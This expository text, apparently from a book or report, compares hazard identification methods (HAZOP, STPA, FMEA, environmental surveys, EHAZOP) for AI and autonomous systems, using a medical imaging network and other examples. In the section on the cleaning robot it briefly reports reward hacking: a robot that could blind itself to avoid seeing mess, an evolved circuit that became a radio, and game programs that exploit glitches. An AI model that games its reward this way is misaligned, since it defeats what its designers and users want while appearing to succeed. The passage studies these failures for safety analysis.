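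In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. The hospital sends a different mix of images, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same. Suppose the network is wrong on 2% of sharp images and 12% of grainy ones. If 90% of the development images were sharp, the network's overall error rate was 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If a mobile scanner then makes half the images grainy, the error rate rises to 7%.

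In prior probability shift, p(y) changes, so the disease becomes more or less common, while sick patients and healthy patients each look the same on a scan as before. Suppose the network returns Treatment for 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. In development, 10% of patients were sick, so out of 1,000 patients the network would treat 90 sick and 45 healthy ones, and two-thirds of its treatments would be right. The hospital then starts screening people without symptoms, of whom 1% are sick. Out of 1,000 of them, the network treats 9 sick people and about 50 healthy ones, so only about 15% of its treatments are right. Yet total errors fall from 55 to about 51, because there are fewer sick patients to miss. Staff who watched only the overall error rate would think the network had improved slightly.

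In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the correct answer for the same image is different. Suppose doctors used to treat any growth of 6 mm or more, but because of new research they now leave growths under 8 mm alone. If 40 patients in every 1,000 have a growth between those sizes, the network still sends all 40 for treatment they don't need.

Comparing new images with old ones reveals covariate shift, and can also reveal prior probability shift, because fewer scans show disease. It can't reveal concept shift, because the images don't change. To detect that, someone has to check the network's answers against current medical opinion. Alexander and colleagues state their requirement in terms of images, so a hospital could meet it and still miss a concept shift. They say that techniques exist for detecting all three kinds of shift, but that people still have to work out how to apply them adequately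 where safety depends on the result.

### Independent data and human checks

A separate team should test the finished network on data that the developers never used. Alexander and colleagues call this only superficially straightforward, because it is unclear how much independence is enough. Using scans from different patients may not be sufficient. If the same radiologist labelled both sets of scans and always misses a certain early sign, the network learns to miss it too, and the test scores that mistake as a correct answer.

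Alexander and colleagues suggest using old records that contain both the original diagnosis and what later happened to the patient. These can reveal a wrong All-Clear when the patient comes back for treatment. They are less useful for finding unnecessary treatment, since a patient who stayed well after therapy might have stayed well without it. The data should also include images corrupted in the scanner or on the way to the network, though the correct diagnosis for those can be hard to decide.

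Once the system is in service, a person could check a regular sample of its diagnoses. Alexander and colleagues point out that this measures how often the person and the machine disagree, and that it assumes the person is always right. But if the network errs on 1% of scans and the checker on 3%, independently of each other, about three-quarters of the disagreements are the checker's mistakes.

Developers may instead claim that the system only gives advice and that a doctor makes the decision. Alexander and colleagues set two conditions for this claim. The doctor needs an independent way to check the advice, and investigators must not automatically blame a doctor who went against it when something goes wrong. Even then, doctors may come to trust the system too much and stop checking. If the network is right 97% of the time, a doctor who checks 100 results finds about three errors and may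 feel that the other 97 checks were wasted.

### Nearly solved, open and possibly unsolvable problems

Alexander and colleagues sort challenges into three levels by how close they are to being solved. The easiest are nearly solved, as methods exist and people have to settle the details. These include detecting distribution shift, sample checks and keeping advisory systems advisory. SASWG planned to define these needs precisely, direct developers to published solutions and leave the rest to developers and regulators. It warned that solving only these problems would probably not be enough to deploy "anything of note" safely.

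Other problems are open, with several competing approaches and no clear winner. They include ensuring that validation data is independent, measuring how thoroughly a network has been tested, and making sure that a driver is ready to take back control. Developers also build networks with popular software libraries that were not written to safety-critical standards. Alexander and colleagues consider this open problem more commercial than technical, because certified versions may appear only if there is a market for them.

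The remaining problems may have no solution. A system that keeps learning in service can develop new faults. Cars from competing manufacturers might be dangerous together even if each is safe alone, much as simple trading programs can cause sudden market crashes. SASWG intended to say plainly that nobody can currently solve problems like these, so that developers would not waste effort trying.

A team should not use these levels to rank hazards, because a nearly solved problem can still kill people if nobody applies the solution. Some of the placements are also debatable. Keeping a doctor attentive is rated nearly solved and keeping a driver attentive is rated open, although people lose concentration in both jobs. The driver has much less time to recover, which may justify the difference. Distribution shift is rated nearly solved for a fixed network and possibly unsolvable for a system that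 keeps learning, so a single assumption about the technology can move a problem from the easiest level to the hardest.

### The cleaning robot and its later record

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) works through a different invented system, a robot that cleans an office. It groups the robot's possible failures by where the design went wrong. The designers might reward the wrong thing. If they reward only speed, the robot may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (a negative side effect). If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). The designers might also know what they want but find it impractical to check often, so the robot never properly learns to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. Finally, the learning process might cause the harm, because the robot experiments with a wet mop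 in an electrical socket or applies office habits on a factory floor where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues also used such examples to test remedies, and found problems with some that sound reasonable in general terms. A designer could penalise the robot for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but then the robot would also resist changes that other people made. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could instead penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings, but it might then destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

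Some reward hacking had already happened in real programs. Amodei and colleagues cite a program that was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time, but instead evolved a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They also cite game-playing programs that won by exploiting glitches.

SASWG rightly remarks that this list leans towards reinforcement learning, since the robot acts, explores and collects rewards. Alexander and colleagues also thought its definition of safety very broad. But some of the failures can occur in another form in the imaging example. The imaging network collects no rewards in service, but if the developers leave Re-Image answers out of the error count, training can push it to return Re-Image for every difficult scan. The developers would have a chance to notice this before release, whereas Alexander and colleagues point out that a system that learns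 in service can acquire harmful side effects while in use.

Later authors kept using the robot example. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) goes through the same five problems and repeats the vase example. It also describes the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simulated test environments. In one of them, a program has to reach a location without making irreversible changes. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the robot works in a home and breaks valuable objects to clean faster. This repetition shows that the example is easy to share, but it adds no evidence that these five problems are the ones that hurt people.

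In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for such evidence by comparing three of the five problems with real cases. For unsafe exploration they chose fatal crashes of an Uber test car and a Tesla on Autopilot. In both cases, they argue, the companies were in effect testing on public roads and should have expected technical failures, and the crash investigators mainly criticized the safety measures. Uber's managers could review how its test drivers behaved but rarely did so, and the Tesla driver relied too heavily on the automation. For costly oversight they chose IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments from guidelines and journal articles because it had no access to patient records. Doctors changed how they treated lung cancer after a new drug proved very effective in a group of 55 patients, but Watson's recommendations stayed the same because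 only four of the 55 had lung cancer. This is also an example of concept shift, since the right treatment for the same kind of patient changed.

Raji and Dobbe chose cases that fit the categories, so their comparison can't measure what share of real failures the categories cover. They did not examine reward hacking. Calling a test drive "exploration" also stretches the term, which Amodei and colleagues used for a learning program's own trial actions. Their main criticism still holds, because the cleaning robot example has no test driver and no manager who neglects to review the driver, so nobody could have derived Uber's failure from it.

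### What simplification removes

An invented system can fail only in the parts its author gave it, as SASWG's own paper shows. The paper uses the imaging example to illustrate the nearly solved problems and the open ones, but not those that may be unsolvable. The example is a fixed network working alone, so it cannot learn something dangerous in service or interact badly with another manufacturer's machine, and Alexander and colleagues used other systems to discuss those problems. Analysing the imaging example also could not have identified the behaviour updates on the automotive list in *Safety*.

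Raji and Dobbe observe that discussions of AI safety often neglect the ordinary stages of engineering, such as specification, integration and maintenance. They also count harms that occur before a system runs, such as harms to poorly paid workers who label disturbing images. The cleaning robot example begins with a finished robot in an office, so it leaves these workers out.

Changing the written assumptions brings some of the missing parts back. The changes in this table are invented.

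| Assumption in the imaging example | Changed assumption | Hazard that appears |
|---|---|---|
| The network stays fixed | The supplier updates it every month | A new version no longer recognises a rare form of the disease |
| Images come only from suitable scanners | The hospital borrows a scanner during repairs | The network misreads images unlike its training data |
| No other machine acts on the result | A booking system cancels follow-up visits after an All-Clear | Nobody sees the patient again after a wrong All-Clear |
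| Staff use the system as intended | A busy clinic uses it for children | The network classifies children after training only on adults |
| Everyone wants a correct result | Someone tampers with the images | An attacker chooses the diagnosis |

Some hazards appear only when two assumptions change together. If the supplier updates the network and several hospitals use it, two hospitals may run different versions. A patient who moves between them could then get Treatment from one and All-Clear from the other for the same image.

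This technique works only on assumptions that somebody has noticed. Authors have difficulty noticing the assumptions in their own examples, so another person should write a second list from the description alone. For each object, that person can ask who supplies it, who repairs it, who else uses it and who might want it to fail.

### Why imagined failures seem likely

Working through a scenario can make it seem more probable than it is. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict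 that the team would play in a major bowl game, but their predictions of the season record did not show the effect. Asking some students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no difference.

Carroll's explanation was availability, which also helped to explain the fault tree results. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review, found that people generally become more confident in a possibility after imagining or explaining it, but proposed a different reason. It suggested that people temporarily assume the possibility is true in order to imagine or explain it, and that this assumption makes them search for and weigh evidence in ways that disfavor the alternatives.

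If availability is the cause, a dull scenario should distort people's judgement less than a vivid one. If the temporary assumption is the cause, making the scenario duller won't help much, and analysts make that assumption every time they work through a failure.

Other studies suggest why invented systems may be especially persuasive. Tešić and Hahn note that people believe simple explanations more readily, and an invented system is simple by design. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to the claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match. None of these experiments had engineers rate hazards, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a safety team.

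Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen, and writing down its assumptions offers some protection against overestimating its likelihood. Suppose an analyst imagines a patient with a rare form of the disease, scanned at night, on a borrowed scanner, while her doctor is on leave. If each of these conditions holds one time in ten, independently of the others, all four hold together one time in 10,000. The analyst can remove the conditions one by one to see which ones the harm depends on. If the borrowed scanner is enough by itself, the dangerous situation is a thousand times more common than the full scenario. Someone who did not write the scenario should make the final estimate.

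### Findings that depend on one assumption

Analysts overgeneralise from an invented system when they remember a finding but forget the assumption behind it. For example, the claim that tests before release show how the system will behave is reasonable for a fixed network that receives familiar images, but false for a system that keeps learning.

Alexander and colleagues say that the worst single failure of the medical system is one unnecessary death. That is true if a failure means one wrong diagnosis in one hospital. But suppose 200 hospitals each use the network for 30 scans a day, and a faulty version raises the error rate by one percentage point. That single fault would cause 60 extra wrong diagnoses every day.

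As with experts' answers, it helps to note the condition beside each finding. With an invented system, the analyst can also reverse the condition and work through the example again. The finding that no single output is always safe still holds if the network learns in service, because patients still need different things. It may not hold for a different task, since a machine that sorts parcels can usually stop without hurting anyone. A second invented system is another good check. The SCSC guidance, which allows for systems that keep learning in operational use, illustrates its terms with both a self-driving car and a medical diagnosis application, so readers can try a general claim on two very different cases.

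### Worked examples as research evidence

Researchers also use worked examples to argue that a method of analysis is good, which requires much stronger evidence than showing that a failure is possible. Rae, Nicholson and Alexander (2010), in *The state of practice in system safety research evaluation*, classified two years of papers from the IET System Safety conference. They found a few observational papers with strong evaluation and many papers offering guidance that nobody had evaluated, most of which gave too little information for anyone to evaluate them later. One conference can't represent the whole field, but this one was for specialists in system safety.

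A worked example on an invented system is weak evidence of how well a hazard identification method works. Its author chooses both the method and the system, and may choose a system that suits the method. The example can show that someone managed to use the method and found hazards with it, but not how many the method misses, because nobody has a complete list of an imaginary system's hazards to compare with the result.

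Alexander co-wrote both this critique and the paper that introduced the imaging example. Alexander and colleagues presented that paper at a Safety-Critical Systems Club symposium, and the University of York's repository lists it as not refereed. In its 2020 guidance, SASWG acknowledges that the objectives came mainly from theory and had not been "proven through use" on a whole autonomous system. The University of York also warns that the examples in its guidance illustrate points about a particular domain or technology and are not exhaustive, and it promises fuller examples from case studies and experiments.

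A better test would be to give the description of an invented system to several teams that had no part in writing it. Each team would apply the method separately and publish its hazards and assumptions, including any that turned out to be wrong. The imaging example would suit this test well because a team could learn the whole system in ten minutes and spend the rest of the day looking for hazards.

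## Searching a design systematically with HAZOP and STPA

A radiologist describes the cases she remembers, and an analyst with an invented system changes the assumptions he has noticed. Both can miss whole parts of a design without realising it. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) make this less likely by having a team divide the design into small parts and ask the same short set of questions about each one, though the team still has to think of the answers.

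### How a HAZOP works

Engineers began using HAZOP on chemical plants in the early 1960s. A team breaks the system into parts, such as a pipe, a software function or a message between two machines, and writes down what the designers intended each part to do. It then combines each part with short prompts called guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". Each combination that makes sense describes a deviation, a way the system could depart from the designers' intention. For every deviation, the team looks for causes and consequences and recommends protection where needed. A trained leader runs the meeting, so the other members need to know the system but not the method. The team can add its own guide words if it agrees on them before starting.

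Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, applied HAZOP to a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock. Many of the deviations concerned messages between machines. Using the guide word "late", they found that a hauler could learn a wheel loader's position too late to keep a safe distance. Using "other than", they found that a hauler could receive the wrong route or a mission could go to the wrong hauler. Either error could send a hauler into an area where people are working.

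### A HAZOP of one data flow in the imaging example

In this invented example, a hospital team examines the flow of images from the pre-processing software to the neural network. The team writes the intention as "Within ten minutes of each scan, the software sends the network one complete image of the patient named in the record."

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No image arrives | The patient hears nothing and takes this as good news |
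| Late | The image arrives after the patient's appointment | The doctor finds last year's All-Clear in the record and takes it for the new result |
| More | The same image arrives twice | The hospital books two courses of therapy |
| Part of | Some of the scan is missing | The network returns All-Clear because the diseased part never arrived |
| Other than | The image shows another patient | Two patients may get each other's results |

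The team spends longest on the last row. If the software swaps the images of a sick patient and a healthy one, the sick patient gets All-Clear and the healthy one gets Treatment. Tests of the network alone would not reveal the swap.

The team finds two possible causes. The software might restart and keep the previous patient's number, or the radiographer might choose the wrong name at the scanner. Someone suggests having the software compare the number stored in the image with the number in the record. This would catch the restart error, but if the radiographer chose the wrong name, both numbers would be wrong in the same way and match. The team therefore also recommends that she ask each patient for a date of birth before the scan.

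None of these rows would lead the team to the suspicious mass that the radiologist remembered, because nothing in that case departs from the design intent. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) explains that HAZOP treats accidents as caused by deviations from the design intent. HAZOP therefore gives a team little help when the intent itself is dangerous.

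### STPA on the action "issue All-Clear"

Nancy Leveson, who has developed STPA since 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when the software, people and rules that control a process fail to keep it out of dangerous states. The same invented team now applies the method's four steps to the imaging example.

The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death or serious injury of a patient. It then lists the hazards that could lead to them. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Leveson limits this list to states the system should never be in. The team writes down three:

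- H1: the record shows All-Clear while the patient has the disease.
- H2: a patient undergoes therapy without needing it.
- H3: a patient waits dangerously long for a result.

The team reverses a hazard to get a safety constraint. H1 becomes the rule that the record must never show All-Clear while the patient has the disease.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Downward arrows show control actions (commands), and upward arrows show feedback. In the imaging example, the hospital's managers are at the top, followed by the doctor, the network and the patient's care. Before considering any unsafe commands, the team notices that no feedback arrow leads up from a patient who has received an All-Clear. If she falls ill six months later and goes to another hospital, nobody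 responsible for the network will find out.

The team then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for "issue All-Clear" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | A healthy patient gets no All-Clear, and her surgeon postpones an urgent operation until it arrives | H3 |
| Provided | The network returns All-Clear for a patient who has the disease | H1 |
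| Wrong time or order | The network returns All-Clear before the second half of the scan arrives | H1 |
| Wrong duration | An All-Clear remains valid in the record after the patient develops new symptoms | H1 |

The last row applies to All-Clear because people can rely on the record for years, which also worried the patients' representative when the hospital consulted its experts. A hurried team might skip the row because All-Clear is a single message and seems to have no duration.

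In the last step, the team works out causal scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could come about. According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. The team uses these four needs to look for causes of a wrong All-Clear:

- The goal may be wrong, because the developers penalised false alarms in training more heavily than missed disease.
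- The action may fail. The network returns Re-Image, but the record software has no field for this answer and leaves an old All-Clear on the screen.
- The observation may be wrong, because the image shows another patient.
- The model may be wrong, because the network learned from adults and the patient is a child.

The third scenario is the same swap the team found with HAZOP, and the second leads to H1 even though the network never issued an All-Clear.

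STPA can also reveal that a design is dangerous even when it works as intended, but whether it does depends on how the team words its hazards. H1 refers to "the disease", so the analysis still leaves out a patient who has a suspicious mass but no sign of that disease. If the team had written "a serious disease visible on the scan", it would have had to ask what the network does about the mass.

### How FMEA differs

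Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from individual components. For each component, the analyst asks how it could fail, what could cause the failure and what effect it would have on the rest of the system. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe a common way of ranking the results, the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × probability of occurrence × difficulty of detection

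With each factor on a scale from 1 to 5, the number ranges from 1 to 125. Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's collision avoidance system and scored a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking at 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. They scored an attacker impersonating a measuring device at 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, but acknowledge that this low score is misleading because an attack could make the whole system unsafe. The probability rating of 1 is also hard to justify, since an attacker chooses when to attack.

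FMEA works well for parts that wear out or break, such as the scanner's detector, but less well for a neural network that gives a wrong answer while every component works. An analyst can enter "wrong All-Clear" as a failure mode of the network, but this does not help identify which patients will get one. FMEA also considers one cause at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two things go wrong together.

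### Things a robot meets outside its mission

A mobile robot has to deal with many things that are not part of its task. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, found that published analyses of service robots often left these out. One analysis covered a robotic walker that crosses a room by itself to help a seated person stand. The published hazards all concerned normal operation, and none involved anything else that might be in the room. A HAZOP of a therapeutic robot for disabled children examined how the child and the robot would interact, but not what the robot might encounter outside its predefined tasks. Dogramadzi and colleagues suggest that developers may not have noticed the problem because they test personal robots in mock homes that lack most of the hazards of real homes.

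Their own method adds a survey of the environment. Analysts use new sets of guide words to look for interactions with features of the surroundings that are unrelated to the robot's mission. For a hypothetical robot waiter, an analysis of the mission would cover spilled soup and orders brought to the wrong table. A survey of the restaurant would add a guide dog asleep between the tables and a crowd leaving during a fire alarm, when a robot that stops whenever people come close could block the exit.

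Such encounters also matter legally. In the UK and many other European countries, manufacturers have to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and one defence is that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A manufacturer would struggle to use this defence for harm involving a guide dog in a restaurant, even if dogs were not in the specification.

Dogramadzi and colleagues tested the method in several small trials at their laboratory in Bristol in 2011 and 2012. Because they had developed it themselves, independent teams would need to repeat the trials to show how many extra hazards it finds.

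The idea also applies to systems that do not move. In the imaging example, a maintenance engineer might scan a plastic test object to adjust the scanner. If that image reached the network, the network would have to return one of its three answers, and the software might file that answer under the last patient's name.

### Guide words for ethical hazards

In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) present EHAZOP, which keeps HAZOP's guide words but redefines a deviation as a difference between what the system does and what its users expect, even if the designers intended that behaviour. For example, a team can ask what would happen if a robot had more autonomy than its user expects.

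Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis tried the method on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. Using the guide word "more", they identified lack of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence. Using "opposite", they identified deception and loss of trust. They ran out of time before covering all the guide words, but some of the hazards they found, including erosion of confidence, do not appear in the usual lists of ethical hazards.

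The participants thought they would have missed several of these hazards without EHAZOP, and that the discussion after the guide words was the most useful part. However, no other group discussed Ari without guide words, so five people with such varied backgrounds might have found the same hazards in an ordinary conversation. Menon and Rainer were also testing their own method, and describe the workshop as a proof of concept.

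In the imaging example, a patient who reads "All-Clear" probably expects a doctor to have looked at her scan, but no one has, and the designers never intended anyone to. A HAZOP team would find no deviation, but an EHAZOP team could find one by asking where the system involves less human attention than patients expect.

### STPA for frontier AI

Mylius (2025) applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He observed that the safety frameworks of companies developing these systems mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He used STPA on an existing sketch of a safety argument and identified causes of harm that he believes an unstructured analysis could miss.

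This evidence is limited because Mylius did not compare the results with those of an unstructured analysis. He also assumed that a threat model had already supplied the hazards, and he developed scenarios for only four unsafe control actions. The exercise therefore shows how STPA can trace the causes of known hazards, but not whether it would have found them. Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to the companies' existing methods and a check on their coverage.

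### What the comparisons found

Heikkilä and colleagues made the most relevant comparison of HAZOP and STPA for autonomous machines. They studied driverless carriers that share the roads of a container terminal with trucks, manually operated machines, pedestrians and cyclists. Three researchers used STPA, and a separate team of two used HAZOP. Both teams worked from the same system description and took about the same time.

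The HAZOP and STPA teams identified mostly similar scenarios, many of them about commands that came late or in the wrong order. This makes sense because STPA's four types of unsafe control action resemble the usual HAZOP guide words. The HAZOP team could have added guide words specific to autonomy but found none. Heikkilä and colleagues thought that STPA was better at bringing out the context of each command and whether the machine had carried it out. But they gave no counts of scenarios or overlap, so the similarity is only the impression of the people who did the work, and the teams had exchanged some ideas at the start.

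Sulaman and colleagues counted the hazards that STPA and FMEA found in a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA, and another then used FMEA without reviewing the earlier results. Together they found 30 hazards. According to the paper's summary, both analysts found 13 of these, the STPA analyst alone found nine and the FMEA analyst alone found eight. The paper's row-by-row comparison gives 11, 11 and eight, apparently because two of the STPA entries each match two FMEA entries.

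By the row-by-row count, the two analysts together found 30 hazards. The STPA analyst found 22 of them (73%) and the FMEA analyst found 19 (63%). If all 30 are real, these percentages are upper limits on coverage, because any hazard that both analysts missed would lower them. Only the FMEA analyst identified the attacker as a hazard.

The results only partly support the claim by STPA's supporters that it finds more hazards involving software, human error and interactions between components. The FMEA analyst found about as many software hazards as the STPA analyst, but found no interaction hazards that the STPA analyst had missed. Neither found any hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it relies on a driver to respond to its warnings, and a driver who trusts the automatic brake may stop watching the road.

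Because the study had only one analyst per method, differences in the results could come from the analyst, the method, or both. Khastgir and colleagues' experts disagreed widely even when rating the same two events by the same method, so two people using FMEA might also have produced quite different lists.

A larger experiment reduces this problem. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students use STPA, FMEA and fault trees on three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups of seven and gave them paper templates so that differences between software tools would not affect the results. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but needed more time. They rated the three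 techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

The experiment counted requirements rather than measuring coverage, so a student who split one requirement into three would get a higher count without making the system any safer. The participants were also beginners, and experienced engineers might be faster with STPA or get more out of FMEA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, who favoured STPA, had expected it to be both more effective and more efficient, but they reported that only the first expectation held.

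Other comparisons rely more on judgement. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared all four for automatic emergency braking. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, is used to study how ordinary variations in several functions can combine to cause trouble. They evaluated the methods with a theory of why people accept and use new technology. This can help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but it does not show how many hazards each method misses. Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, preferred STPA to functional hazard analysis for systems with several interacting, software-intensive parts.

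Many of the favourable results for STPA come from people with a stake in it. Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers, or people involved in its development, ran the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one comparison, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, the researchers identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. These may well be real omissions, but researchers who set out to show that a new method improves on an old analysis have a reason to keep looking until they find something.

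The official STPA handbook, published in 2018, goes further. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, it claims, without giving direct references, that in every comparison STPA has found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. This claim is hard to reconcile with the eight hazards that only the FMEA analyst found.

### What each method tends to miss

A HAZOP team can apply guide words only to what is in its description of the design. The HAZOP standard calls for an accurate and complete description, but the developers of a new autonomous system may not have one, and even a complete description may not match how the system is actually used. If the hospital borrows a mobile scanner every summer and the scanner is not in the documents, the team's worksheet will have no row for it.

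The team's imagination is another limit. In the imaging example, "other than" could mean another patient, another part of the body, a plastic test object or an image that an attacker has altered. A team that lists only another patient has still filled in the row, so a reader can't tell that the team stopped early.

STPA depends entirely on the control structure. The handbook claims that the four types of unsafe control action are complete. That may be true of any single command, but analysts can't apply the four types to a command that is missing from the diagram. An attacker who changes images has no place in the hospital's hierarchy, so the team will probably leave the attacker out unless someone decides to include security. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very hard to check whether a control structure contains everything it should at the right level of detail.

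Dobbe uses a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits to show how much the boundary matters. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using a system that classified people by risk. Many families went into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that analysts would naturally have identified these dangers if they had included people's finances and health in the process under control. But he wrote this after the scandal, when it was easy to see what to include, and analysts who draw the boundary before any harm occurs have to guess.

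Both methods produce long tables, and a full table looks complete even when a recommendation doesn't address the problem in its row. In the quarry analysis by Ul Muram and colleagues, one row describes a mission that goes to the wrong hauler because a person gives the wrong command and the management system doesn't detect the error. The recommendation is to use an efficient networking protocol, but the protocol would still deliver the wrong command.

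A cell marked "not applicable" can hide a similar mistake. Sulaman and colleagues' STPA table covers 14 signals and commands, and under "stopped too soon" it marks 13 of them "N/A", including the command to apply the brakes. But a car that releases its brakes before it has slowed enough can hit something. The analyst left this hazard off the list even though the column heading was a prompt to consider it.

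Reviewers are unlikely to notice gaps like these by reading the finished table. In Fischhoff and colleagues' experiments, people were poor at noticing branches missing from a fault tree, and a hazard table with 300 tidy rows may look even more complete. A better check is to give a reviewer the design and a blank table to fill in for one part of it, then compare the result with the team's table. The review should also cover the cells that the team marked as not applicable, each of which should have a reason beside it.

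### Choosing a method and allowing enough time

Wang and Wagner (2018) recommend STPA for projects whose design keeps changing, because a team can begin with a rough, high-level architecture, whereas FMEA and fault trees need a detailed and stable one. Wagner also co-wrote the student experiment and had proposed using STPA in this way in 2016, so he has an interest in the method. Heikkilä and colleagues found the control structure very difficult to draw without a detailed description of the system, but they thought the difficulty could be useful because it shows designers which parts of the structure they have not yet defined. A team that uses STPA early will therefore probably have to redraw the diagram several times.

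HAZOP makes more sense than STPA once the design is fairly settled, especially if the system exchanges many messages. It is also easier to introduce, since most people quickly understand the idea of a deviation. Heikkilä and colleagues found that STPA's text-heavy documents sometimes hindered group work. In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) stress the importance of correct vocabulary. Their list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems can save a new team time, though the team should still write its own list first.

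FMEA is the obvious choice if the main concern is hardware that wears out. If the system moves among the public, the team should add an environmental survey to whichever other method it uses. HAZOP and STPA do not produce accident probabilities, which some regulators want. Manzur Tirado, Brown and Valdez Banda (2020), in *Risk and Safety Management of Autonomous Systems*, recommend STPA for autonomous ships but warn that it can't fully satisfy the International Maritime Organization's formal safety assessment because it doesn't produce these probabilities.

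The time either method takes depends heavily on the size of the design. Sulaman and colleagues say a typical HAZOP team has five or six people plus a leader. Suppose a team of six, including the leader, examines 40 data flows with eight guide words each. At five minutes for each of the 320 combinations, the meetings take about 27 hours, or 160 hours of staff time, not counting preparation and follow-up.

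For STPA, checking 25 control actions against four types of unsafe control action takes only 100 questions. However, the team also has to draw the control structure beforehand and work out scenarios afterwards, and some control actions will be unsafe in several ways. Manzur Tirado and colleagues call the method very resource intensive because it takes a lot of experts' time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, which would be five person-months if they worked half-time. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If so, the five months were well spent, although a defect is easier to connect with an incident after the incident has happened.

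The evidence is mixed on which method is faster. The analyses by Heikkilä and colleagues and by Sulaman and colleagues took about the same time with either method, whereas Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's students were slower with STPA. A company whose engineers have never used STPA should allow extra time for the first project or bring in an experienced facilitator.

A hospital with only three days to analyze the imaging system could spend the first on STPA, limited to the actions "issue All-Clear" and "start Treatment" because they can do the most harm. On the second day, it could run a HAZOP on the data flows that lead to those actions. On the third, two people could walk from the scanner to the records office and write down everything they see that is not in the design documents.

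## Deriving hazards from software safety principles

HAZOP and STPA start from a description of the system. Analysts can also start from conditions that all safe software must meet, and ask how a particular system could fail to meet them. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, derives a short list of such conditions, called the "4+1" principles, from good engineering practice and from standards for aircraft, railway and car software. The "+1" principle governs how thoroughly to establish the other four.

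### The 4+1 principles

In plain words, the principles are:

1. Developers write safety requirements for every way the software could contribute to a hazard.
2. The intent of those requirements survives as developers break them down into more detailed ones.
3. The software meets the requirements.
4. Developers find and deal with any hazardous behaviour that comes from the software's own design or from mistakes in building it.
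5. (The "+1") The more the software contributes to risk, the more confident the developers need to be that the other four principles hold.

Hawkins and colleagues explain the need for specific requirements with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to a patient at a set rate. The software in some pumps read one key press as several, so a rate of 10 mL per hour could become 100. A requirement that one press must never count as two prompts people to test for this fault, while a requirement that the pump must work correctly covers it without prompting a test. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, about 1% of which were deaths. The reports cover every kind of problem, so they don't show how many deaths software caused.

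For the principle about intent, they use a landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down in heavy rain, did not slow down enough, left the runway and hit an earth embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Besides its wheel brakes, the aircraft had spoilers (panels on the wings) and thrust reversers to slow it on the ground. Deploying either in flight could be catastrophic, so the designers required both to stay off until the aircraft had landed. The software had to work out from sensor readings whether it had. In the simplified account by Hawkins and colleagues, it applied these rules:

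- The spoilers could deploy if each of the two main landing gear carried more than 12 tons, or if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The thrust reversers could deploy only if each of the two main landing gear carried more than 12 tons.

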